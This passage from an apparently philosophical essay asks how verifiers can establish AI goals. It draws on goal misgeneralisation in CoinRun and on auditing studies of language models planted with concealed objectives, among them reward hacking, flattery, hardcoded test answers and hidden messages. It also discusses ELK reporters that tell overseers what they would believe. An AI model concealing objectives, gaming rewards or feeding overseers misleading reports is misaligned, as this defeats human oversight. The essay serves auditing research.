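All this favours the internalist when the aim is to predict the agent's behaviour. The agent's training history shows what earned the reward, but its present dispositions, which its weights fix, determine where it goes when somebody moves the coin.

### What makes it an error

Externalists can reply that the agent did something wrong only under a wide description. Running to the end of a level is a good way to play some games. It counts as a failure in CoinRun only because the developers wanted the agent to get the coin, and nobody could learn that from the weights.

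The definition that Langosco and colleagues use supports this reply. They decide whether an agent is pursuing any goal by comparing how well its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In their simulations on a small grid, a route that led reliably to the right place had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and so did one that led reliably to the target's former location. A route that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The comparison can therefore separate a capable agent from an incapable one, but it can't show whether the capable agent has the right goal. For that, they have to add the score on the intended task.

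In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the developer meant the agent to collect lines. If the developer wanted it to collect yellow things, it was working well.

The method Armstrong and colleagues promoted also needed this information from outside. After exploring new levels without reward, their system produced two hypotheses about the goal, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It could then show a person a picture illustrating each and let them choose. With that single choice and some further training, it got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% when it had to pursue an average of the two hypotheses.

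An internalist can grant all this and still deny that the agent's goal was the coin. The error may be a mismatch between the agent's goal and what its developers wanted, and only what the developers wanted lies outside the agent. I think this description is better because it explains both why the agent ran past the coin and why anyone minded. But it means that verifying goals requires some wide facts, because the verifier has to compare the agent's goal with something people want in the world.

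### Whether the history settles the matter

Externalists can also object that the training history never singled out the coin as the goal. The coin was at the end of every training level, so a careful reader of the history should have reported that it fitted both getting the coin and reaching the end.

Fred Dretske raised this kind of problem in 1986 using the example of seabed bacteria that cannot live with oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Selection favoured the magnets for doing both, because they indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the direction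 of the field. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* calls the difficulty of finding determinate functions the main objection to such theories, and PhilArchive lists contrasting replies by Neander and Papineau.

A defender of "the coin" might answer that the reward program checked for contact with the coin, not for the agent's position. But suppose a developer trains the agent twice, from the same starting weights and on the same levels in the same order. The first reward program checks whether the agent has touched the coin, and the second checks whether it has reached the spot where the coin happens to be. The two programs give the same reward at every moment of training, so, rounding errors aside, the two runs produce identical weights. If the wording of the reward program counts as part of the training history, the theory assigns different goals to two agents that will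 both run past a moved coin. If the wording doesn't count, the history doesn't determine which goal the agent has.

An engineer could build this version of Twin Earth in an afternoon, and it shows how little the dispute over "the coin" matters for prediction. The training history is still useful to a verifier because it shows that the agent has only seen coins at the end of a level, so she knows to test it with coins placed elsewhere. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes the general point that externalism gives external facts some role in fixing meaning but does not justify ignoring internal ones.

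### Which levels count as evidence

Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. For two candidate goals, it comes to this:

odds of coin against end, after watching = odds before × P(behaviour | coin) / P(behaviour | end)

When the coin is at the end of a level, both goals lead to the same behaviour. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds don't change whether the verifier watches ten such levels or 100,000. If a developer generates 1,000 levels and randomises the coin's position in 2% of them, at most 20 levels can distinguish the two goals. The number may be lower, because a random position can still be at the end of the level or directly in the agent's path.

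Twenty levels can still provide a lot of evidence, though the other 980 add none. Suppose an agent heading for the end would pick up the coin by accident in 55% of the twenty, and an agent seeking the coin would get it in 90%. If the levels are independent, each coin the agent collects multiplies the odds in favour of "coin" by 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6, and each coin it misses multiplies them by 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. Collecting 18 of the 20 coins shifts the odds by a factor of about 350 towards "coin", while collecting 11 shifts them by a factor of about 3,400 towards "end". The verifier can also build such levels after training, so she doesn't need the developer to have included them.

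However, moving the coin can't distinguish between goals that don't involve the coin. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and every time went through and kept moving right, so even "the end of the level" did not quite describe its goal.

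A verifier who had looked inside the network might have got this wrong. Besides the part that chooses actions, the network has a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps to guide training, so it is a natural place to look for the agent's goal. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A verifier who relied on these estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

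Although dispositions are internal, verifiers have to find them partly by varying the environment. This doesn't concede the externalist's point, because the verifier is finding out what the same weights do with different inputs, not where the agent will be working. Inspecting the network is still useful because nobody can try every environment, and an internal clue, such as a strong response to walls, can suggest which ones to try. The audit of a language model with a planted objective tests how much such clues can reveal.

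### How much variation is enough

Small changes in training sometimes have large effects. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region. A verifier can't assume that a proportion that worked in one game will work in another.

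*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a small proportion of distinguishing levels can fail to rule out a proxy goal. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore produce this policy. For example, if 2% of levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.03, an agent could ignore the coin completely and still score within ε of the best possible. The theorem shows only that this can happen.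 Which policy training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily, and in CoinRun, having 2% of levels distinguishing made a large difference.

They recommend a method in which an adversary looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For example, if the agent is ignoring the cheese, the adversary will move it. They prove that a policy that is nearly optimal against such an adversary is also nearly optimal on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the developer can build the distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour in them. In their experiments with mazes and similar grid-worlds, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random levels did, but they did not always prevent it.

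### Language-model agents

The evidence about language models is less direct. *Institutional AI* (2026) still relies on CoinRun, the keys and chests, and an older test of Gopher, a language model built by DeepMind. Gopher had to work out the value of an expression, asking the user for any values it needed. When the expression had no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question. "Ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question" lead to the same behaviour when exactly one value is missing, so only other cases can distinguish them. It is doubtful that the redundant question shows Gopher had the wrong goal, since it could equally be a habit.

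*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem for any trained agent. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new conditions. Like the theorem about distinguishing levels, this claim does not specify how often that happens.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a likely source of the ambiguity in language-model agents. Fine-tuning on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of work that is correct, and over a long task even a small difference between the two goals can affect many actions before anyone notices. Some developers use process reward models, which score the steps of an agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. The evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and supports using them when someone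 can check each step individually. It does not show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

To tell the two goals apart, a verifier would need a task where bad work looks good to whoever is giving the feedback, which is the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun. She might give a coding agent a program with a fault that the automatic tests don't catch, and see whether the agent fixes it after the tests pass. Such tasks are harder to build than CoinRun levels because she has to know about a fault that the people or programs doing the scoring would miss.

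## Auditing a language model with a planted objective

A verifier who could read a system's goals directly from its internals would not have to build such tasks. Chalmers proposes a long-term research project to do this, called *thought logging*. A separate program would take the facts about an AI system's algorithm and internal states, and perhaps some about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's goals and beliefs. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning this game, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win it, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

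No log could be complete, since a system that believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. The logger might list only the attitudes active at the time, or only the most important ones. Chalmers takes a possible format from Lewis, whose interpreter would have recorded how strongly Karl believed or desired something, when, and which sentence expressed it in which context. The context matters because an exact copy of the chess program in another match could produce the same log, with "this game" referring to a different game.

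If content depends on a system's surroundings, Chalmers thinks the logger could be designed in three ways. It could take environmental facts as additional input, though it may be hard to say in advance which ones it needs, and some may be unknown. It could record only narrow content. Or it could use environmental facts where it has them and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers suggests that narrow content may serve many of the purposes of interpretability, which leaves open whether ruling out harm is one of them.

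He also thought that nobody yet had a broad and reliable method for producing such a log. In more limited work, researchers have planted an objective in a language model to see whether auditors can find it.

### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran what they called an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In an auditing game, one team prepares a model with a known fault, and other people try to discover the fault without being told what it is. Here the fault was an objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

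Four teams are a small sample, and the number that won does not show whether they relied on the model's activations, its answers or its training data. The same people cannot play again because they know the answer. AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, so an experimenter can add or remove a tool and compare the results over many attempts.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling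 many agents worked about as well as running four and having someone who already knew the answer pick out the correct one. Anthropic also used the game while developing the agent and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were the key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. An internal clue can thus help an auditor find a habit, but this habit is only a symptom. To identify the objective as reward hacking, an auditor also has to work out why a model would have such a habit.

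### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether such results would hold for other models and faults. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to play PRISM-4, an invented assistant from an invented company, Nexus Research. Each version of PRISM-4 had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

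The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it, an idea taken from Marks and colleagues. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers then trained them not to. The milder version of this training used example answers that revealed nothing, and the tougher version also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

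The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. The attempt counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because a verifier with ten hypotheses about a real system still has to find out which, if any, is right.

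| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations that another auditing agent had already held with the model | 30.9% |
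| Altering the activations to make the model more "honest" | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points against the tougher concealment training.

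These rates depend partly on how well the agents used their tools, and the agents sometimes wasted good evidence. One model hardcoded the test answers to impossible programming problems and presented the result as a complete solution. Its features matched the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They could tell from the features what the behaviour was about, but not the model's attitude to it. In other runs, altering the activations for honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false confessions.

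The planted behaviours also differ in how much they resemble goals. The researchers say one model "secretly wants" its user to become attached to it, which sounds like a goal. Another simply gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters everyone has predicted some of its outputs, but hasn't shown whether the model is seeking approval or just has a habit with no further aim.

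Auditors have done better when the saboteur does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models. A method that catches such models only half the time would still catch all three in one test out of eight, so the result is weak evidence that the method is reliable. It is even weaker evidence about models that conceal what they are doing.

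### Internal, behavioural and historical evidence

Talking to a model, like moving the coin in CoinRun, is a way of learning about its internal dispositions. An internalist can accept that it is currently a better way than reading activations, so the success of conversation over inspection is not evidence for externalism.

Searching the training data helped Anthropic's agent find the hidden goal. But, as with the CoinRun levels, an auditor can learn from the data what to test even if the data doesn't determine what the goal is. The success of the search therefore need not support the externalist, even though the data is part of the model's history and lies outside the network.

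Much of a model's training history also leaves traces in its weights. When Sheshadri and colleagues had one model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The auditing agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by comparing how the model treated people from different AI laboratories. The evidence about the model's training came from its outputs, and none of the tools that used activations helped with this behaviour.

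None of this shows that an auditor could name an objective from internal evidence alone. The automated agents could always chat with the model, and in the successful cases they used chat to test ideas they got from the internal tools. For example, one set of models expressed scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified this bias in only 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see which features were active, including features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it still had to question the model about AI policy before it could tell what the bias was.

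In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing internal evidence by itself. They trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. One model answered every question as if the user were a woman, for instance when giving health advice, but said it had no information about the user's gender. When such a model refuses to answer a direct question about the secret, the refusal contains no clue, but evidence from the activations at that moment improved the auditor's guesses. The same methods did not help on the original model, before the secret was planted, so the clue came from the training.

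The auditor, however, already knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to use the internal evidence to choose between two answers supplied by the experimenters. Finding a goal is much harder without a list of possible answers. Writing the start of the model's confession for it worked better than using the internal evidence, with a success rate above 90%.

The gender model also shows that the label leaves out whether the model's assumption is true. The model treats every user as a woman, so its internal state may be the same whether a woman or a man is typing, though the assumption is true only of the woman. Cywiński and colleagues call the assumption "secret knowledge", but strictly it is knowledge only when the user is a woman. An auditor can predict the model's advice without knowing the user's gender, but she has to check it to say whether the advice suits the user.

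Something similar applies to the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, which has no access to its users' identities. If the text of the conversation triggers the praise, a stranger who claims to work at Anthropic will get it, and a researcher who doesn't mention her job will not. A better description is therefore that the model gives only praise to anyone who presents themselves as an Anthropic researcher. Under Chalmers's compromise, the log would contain this kind of description. Finding out how many real researchers are getting misleading feedback would still require looking at who uses the model and what they type.

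In the same list of behaviours, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its outputs "only when it believes it is generating synthetic data". The researchers describe the trigger in terms of the model's belief, much as Fodor distinguished acting on P from acting on the belief that P. From this description alone, a verifier could predict when the model would write the messages, given what it believed, but not how many would end up in another company's training data.

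### Where the labels come from

Evidence from inside a network is hard to use until someone has labelled it, and the labels usually depend on facts about the world. The clearest example is a probe, a small program that researchers train to recover some fact from a network's activations.

Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used probes on a network that they had trained to play the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. For the proposition that there is a black tile on square e4, a simple probe would compute

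p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where *a* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the researcher adjusts. For each position in a large set, she compares *p* with the truth, which is 1 if there is a black tile on e4 and 0 if there isn't. She then changes *w* and *b* to reduce the error. If the finished probe is accurate on new positions, the activations carry information about that square.

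The probe's label is correct only because the researcher's records match the board. If she had accidentally marked 0 for every black tile and 1 for everything else, training would have reversed the signs of *w* and *b*. The probe would have been just as accurate by her records, but its label would have been wrong.

A probe might also pick up a correlation that the network never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activity that corresponds to a black tile on e4 into the activity that corresponds to a white one, and see what the network does. In the Othello experiments, the network then made moves that suited a white tile, which is much better evidence that it uses a representation of the board. This test would also expose the reversed records, since the moves would not fit the labels, but only to a researcher who knows the rules of Othello.

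Some mislabellings would pass even that test. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees swaps e4 with d5, and every other square with its opposite, but leaves the rules and starting position unchanged. If someone relabelled all the squares and moves this way, everything would still fit, and only the convention for naming squares would make one set of labels right.

An internalist can reasonably say that this difference doesn't matter for the network, because it plays the same game under either set of labels. The difference matters more in an audit. "Favours country A over country B" might accurately describe a pattern inside a model, but a government would also want to know which countries A and B were, such as whether one of them was Russia.

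Chalmers points out a further difficulty with goals. A researcher can look at an Othello board to see whether a proposition is true, but to train a probe for goals she would need examples of systems whose goals she already knew. Models with planted behaviours supply some examples, since their makers know what they planted, but it is uncertain whether a probe trained on them would work on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, and a goal that emerged throughout training might be more diffuse.

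Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in the example about AI regulation, avoid part of the problem because nobody has to decide beforehand which features to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

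But someone still has to name each feature by looking at what activates it. In that study, Claude did much of the naming and could interpret just under half of the features. Other bridges also activated the Golden Gate feature to some extent. Another feature was labeled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model was being sycophantic. As Chalmers notes, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal *I will be sycophantic*. An auditor who logged that label as a goal would be going beyond the evidence.

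### The case for looking outside the network

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for content in the computational details of neural networks. They grant that the details can be enough in a simple program. Their example is a short program that tries every whole number from 2 to 5008 as a divisor of 5009, finds that none divides it evenly, and reports that 5009 is prime. Being prime means having no such divisor, so the way the program works explains what its report means. The connection strengths in a large neural network provide no comparable explanation.

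They compare the search for one to studying the atoms of a dollar bill to learn why it is valuable. The bill is valuable because of people's practices, which no level of physical detail will reveal. In their view, what an AI system's states are about similarly depends on its history, its environment and the society that uses it, although they allow that its internal state may also contribute.

The comparison works for labels, since nothing in the weights makes "Anthropic" the name of a particular company in San Francisco. But a bank clerk who wants to know whether a bill is forged has to examine the paper and the ink, because she cannot find out from society's practices. A verifier needs facts about the world to state a candidate goal, such as favouring Russia, and facts about the model to find out whether it has that goal. Someone who knew everything about Russia, Anthropic and the English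 language would still not know which of the 56 models had which behaviour.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against taking an AI system's words at face value. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and much else to explain why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and no human word fits that factor. Even a system that writes in English might be using the words to express contents of its own.

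If this is possible, some of the features that Claude could not interpret may have no good label in any human language. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could look for one of their own concepts that plays a similar role, or coin a new word for whatever the system is detecting. The new word may be safer for an auditor, because "Feature 212 is active, and here are fifty examples" is less likely to mislead than a familiar name, though it is also less informative. It could help her predict outputs, but it would not help her much to tell a regulator what the system was aiming at.

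In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that all linguistic meaning depends on what the speaker intends the words to mean, and that language models don't have such intentions. For example, if a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. Deferring to the community that uses the words does not help, in their view, because somebody must still intend one meaning and not another.

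If they are right, a model's confession does not assert anything. An auditor could still use it, because they accept that people can acquire true beliefs from outputs that have no meaning of their own. She would treat the confession as a symptom rather than as testimony, which is sensible anyway because the honesty-steered models readily confessed to faults they did not have. The argument does not directly threaten the thought log either, because the log records Chalmers's generalised attitudes, and a system can have those without intending to communicate anything, as when a chess program aims at winning.

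### Objectives about things that do not exist

There is no company called Nexus Research, and nobody carried out the evaluations described in the 40,000 documents. Yet training on those documents was enough to make a model display the behaviour when told it was PRISM-4. This resembles Segal's example of people who reasoned about phlogiston.

PRISM-4 is an awkward example, because a model that has that name and behaves as the documents describe has some claim to *be* PRISM-4. Reward hacking gives a clearer example. Suppose the training documents describe a reward model (a program that scores a language model's answers during training) that prefers answers mentioning bottled water. The language model comes to aim at satisfying this preference, but the developer made it up, and no reward model has it.

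Segal's argument applies well here. The goal explains why the model keeps mentioning bottled water, and it would explain this equally well if the preference were real. Since the preference does not exist, it cannot give the goal its content. The internalist concludes that whatever explains the outputs is present in the model whether or not the preference is real.

An externalist can answer that only the description as a whole is empty. Bottled water, scores and reward models all exist, and the concepts of them may get their content from the world. The content of the goal could be built from these concepts, just as the idea of a unicorn is built from the ideas of a horse and a horn. This is a reasonable defence of wide content, though it works better for concepts with parts than for those without. It also does not answer Segal's point about explanation, since the model's outputs today do not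 depend on whether the preference is real.

The model's outputs next month might depend on whether its reward model really gives higher scores to answers that mention bottled water. Suppose two developers continue to train identical copies of the model. The first developer's reward model does score those answers higher, so training strengthens the habit. The second developer's reward model does not, and it gives irrelevant answers lower scores, so the habit fades. Each copy changes only because of the scores it receives, as the internalist would expect. But a verifier who had inspected only the weights before training resumed could not have said which copy would keep recommending bottled water.

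## The diamond in the vault and harms defined by the state of the world

An auditor looking for a planted objective can check her answer with the people who planted it. The verifier of a working system may need to know whether the system has information about a harm that everybody else has missed, and then nobody can check her answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using an AI that guards a diamond.

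The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI chooses the actions. The AI's main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's recent pictures and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly.

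Some sequences of actions keep thieves out, but another might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos would look the same, so people would rate them equally, and the search would not favor the sequences that protect the diamond. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find actions that defeat those too.

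They suggest asking the predictor instead. If it can work out that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a picture is blocking the view, it seems to know about the picture. They call getting a system to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means that the knowledge does not appear in the video.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The simplest approach is to add a second output to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this output a reporter, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases where people can't.

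Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's representation of the diamond. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in the room, the direct translator checks the points just above the pedestal. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In the training cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. But if the AI later finds a way to fool people, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone and the human simulator will answer that it is still there.

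Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and people answered all of them correctly. Both reporters then get a perfect score. If people got 20 wrong, only the direct translator would lose marks on those 20, so training would favour the human simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves general versions of both results. If the people or programs that give feedback make mistakes an agent can learn to predict, any agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions will report what those evaluators would believe. Even if the feedback is perfect during training, a training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent as long as the evaluators would be wrong in some other conditions.

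Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would distinguish the two reporters. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what had happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that imitated a very careful observer, who checked for every software flaw the operator could have thought of, would get them right. That reporter would still miss a theft that exploited a fact about transistors that no one knows.

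They also considered penalising reporters for using more computation. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning about the whole scene, whereas the direct translator may only have to look up what the predictor has already worked out. The direct translator could lose this advantage if the predictor represented the room atom by atom, because finding the diamond among the atoms might take more work than imitating a person.

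Christiano and colleagues rejected any method if they could describe one way it might fail, so their examples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The examples also give internalists some support, because the two reporters behave identically in training but work differently inside. A verifier who can examine the network might therefore find evidence that is missing from its training answers.

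### The argument from catastrophe

The vault is a good test of the externalist's reply to the four-step argument for narrow content. Nobody seems to have published the whole reply for AI systems, but it can be stated in five steps.

1. A catastrophe is a state of the world, such as people being dead or the diamond being gone.
2. A verifier has to rule out catastrophes.
3. The same internal state can lead to a catastrophe in some surroundings and not in others.
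4. Systems in the same internal state have the same narrow content.
5. So a verifier who knows only a system's narrow content cannot rule out a catastrophe.

The fourth step is true by definition, and the third is true of almost any useful system. The argument therefore seems sound, but it doesn't show that the verifier needs wide content rather than some other kind of fact about the world. To find out which she needs, it helps to separate thefts that leave a trace inside the system from those that don't.

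### Whether the system registers the tampering

The predictor is in different internal states when it evaluates the two plans with matching videos, because the proposed actions are part of its input and only the resulting pictures are the same. The case therefore only resembles Twin Earth, where Oscar and his twin were internal duplicates. If the predictor also represents what the actions will do, its narrow content differs too. For one plan it represents something like *the stone stays on the pedestal*, and for the other something like *a flat image covers the lens*. A verifier who could read these contents would know which plan to reject without visiting the vault.

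Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, describes a strategy that uses two worlds with the same observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so the strategy is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. This can work only if something inside the predictor differs between the two worlds in a way that reflects the theft.

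A correct prediction doesn't prove that the predictor represents the tampering, because a crude predictor that always predicted a visible diamond on the pedestal would also get both videos right. The verifier could test for this representation with plans in which the tampering eventually shows, for instance because the picture slips. A predictor that predicts the slip probably represents that the picture is there.

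Suppose that a thief took the diamond last night, left a perfect glass copy, and fed every sensor a recording of a quiet evening. The predictor receives the same inputs it would if the diamond were safe, so its activations are the same, and no narrow fact can distinguish the two situations. Even the direct translator would report that the diamond was there, and Christiano and colleagues accept that it will be wrong when the predictor itself is fooled.

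*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. The direct translator's answer about the glass copy is honest but not truthful. The two coincide for sufficiently capable agents in suitable environments, but only where the agent can work out the truth, which a predictor that receives only recordings cannot do. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes a robot's "intrinsic model", which describes its surroundings from its own perspective, from an "extrinsic model", which describes reality.

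Thieves rarely control every sensor, but controlling some of them may be enough to hide a theft. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) considers attackers who can change the readings of some of the devices that count pedestrians in a city. Some attacks replay old counts, but in a more dangerous kind, the attackers invent a pattern of movement and adjust all the readings they control to fit it. These false readings are consistent with one another, so a detector that tests only for statistical irregularities cannot find them. A detector might still catch the attack if it could compare these readings with those from a counter the attackers don't control.

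In some intermediate cases, a system registers that something is odd but not what has happened. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) shows this in language models. It altered each model's answer while the model was still writing it, then measured surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, and examined how the answer continued. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models, yet almost none of them reported the tampering. Most often the answer went off course, though some models repaired it without comment. When a model did mention the anomaly, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing the change.

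These results don't show that the models knew about the tampering and kept quiet. A genuine typo would raise surprisal too, so the models may have represented only that the text was unexpected. A predictor in the vault might similarly respond to a flicker in the recording without representing a theft. Its internal state would then differ from its state on an ordinary night, but a verifier who read its narrow content correctly would learn only about the flicker. That could still be useful, because an unexplained flicker is a good reason to check the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's later work, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, has the more ambitious aim of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will actually stay in the vault from those where it predicts that tampering will make the diamond appear to stay.

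### What the goal is about and where the diamond is

Externalists might hope that wide content would help when narrow content doesn't. Suppose the verifier has established that the AI's goal concerns this particular diamond, and not any stone that looks like it, by tracing the goal to the months when the owner trained the AI to protect the diamond. She then knows that a glass copy would not satisfy the goal, which a description such as *the sparkling stone on the pedestal* might leave unclear.

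But it doesn't tell her whether the diamond is there. The theft happened after the AI acquired its goal, so the goal is about the same diamond whether it is on the pedestal or in the thief's pocket. In the case of the perfect copy, then, the AI has the same narrow and wide content in the safe world and the robbed world, and the only relevant difference is where the diamond is.

The internalist can reply to the argument from catastrophe that the verifier is missing a fact about the vault, which she can learn by opening the door. In the formula for the probability of harm, such facts belong to the terms for the environment, which are separate from the policy, so she doesn't have to include them in a description of the AI's goals.

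*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that supports this reply. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, we might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate may then be wrong. The car's goals need not have changed, on either a narrow or a wide account. The people assessing the car need new information about the traffic.

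### Which internal states are about people

The externalist has a better answer when the harm is to people. "No one is killed" is a requirement about the world. To check it using the AI's internal state, a verifier must know which parts of that state are about people.

Suppose the vault has steel doors heavy enough to crush someone, and the verifier wants to confirm that the AI never chooses a plan it expects to kill a person. She finds an internal state that becomes active when something warm and upright is near a door and makes the AI keep the door open. An internalist can describe its content as *something warm and upright is near the door*. But if the developers used heated dummies in training, the state may respond to both dummies and guards but not to a cleaner kneeling in a thick coat. Somebody has to establish how the state relates to people, because the weights don't contain that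 information.

Christiano and colleagues' informal test for what an AI knows also depends on the world. They look for a question about something real and a feature of the AI's computation that reliably correlates with that thing. The correlation should also help explain the AI's success. An exact duplicate of the AI could fail this test if, in its surroundings, the same feature correlated with something else. They offer the test as a list of strong evidence for knowledge, not as a definition of it.

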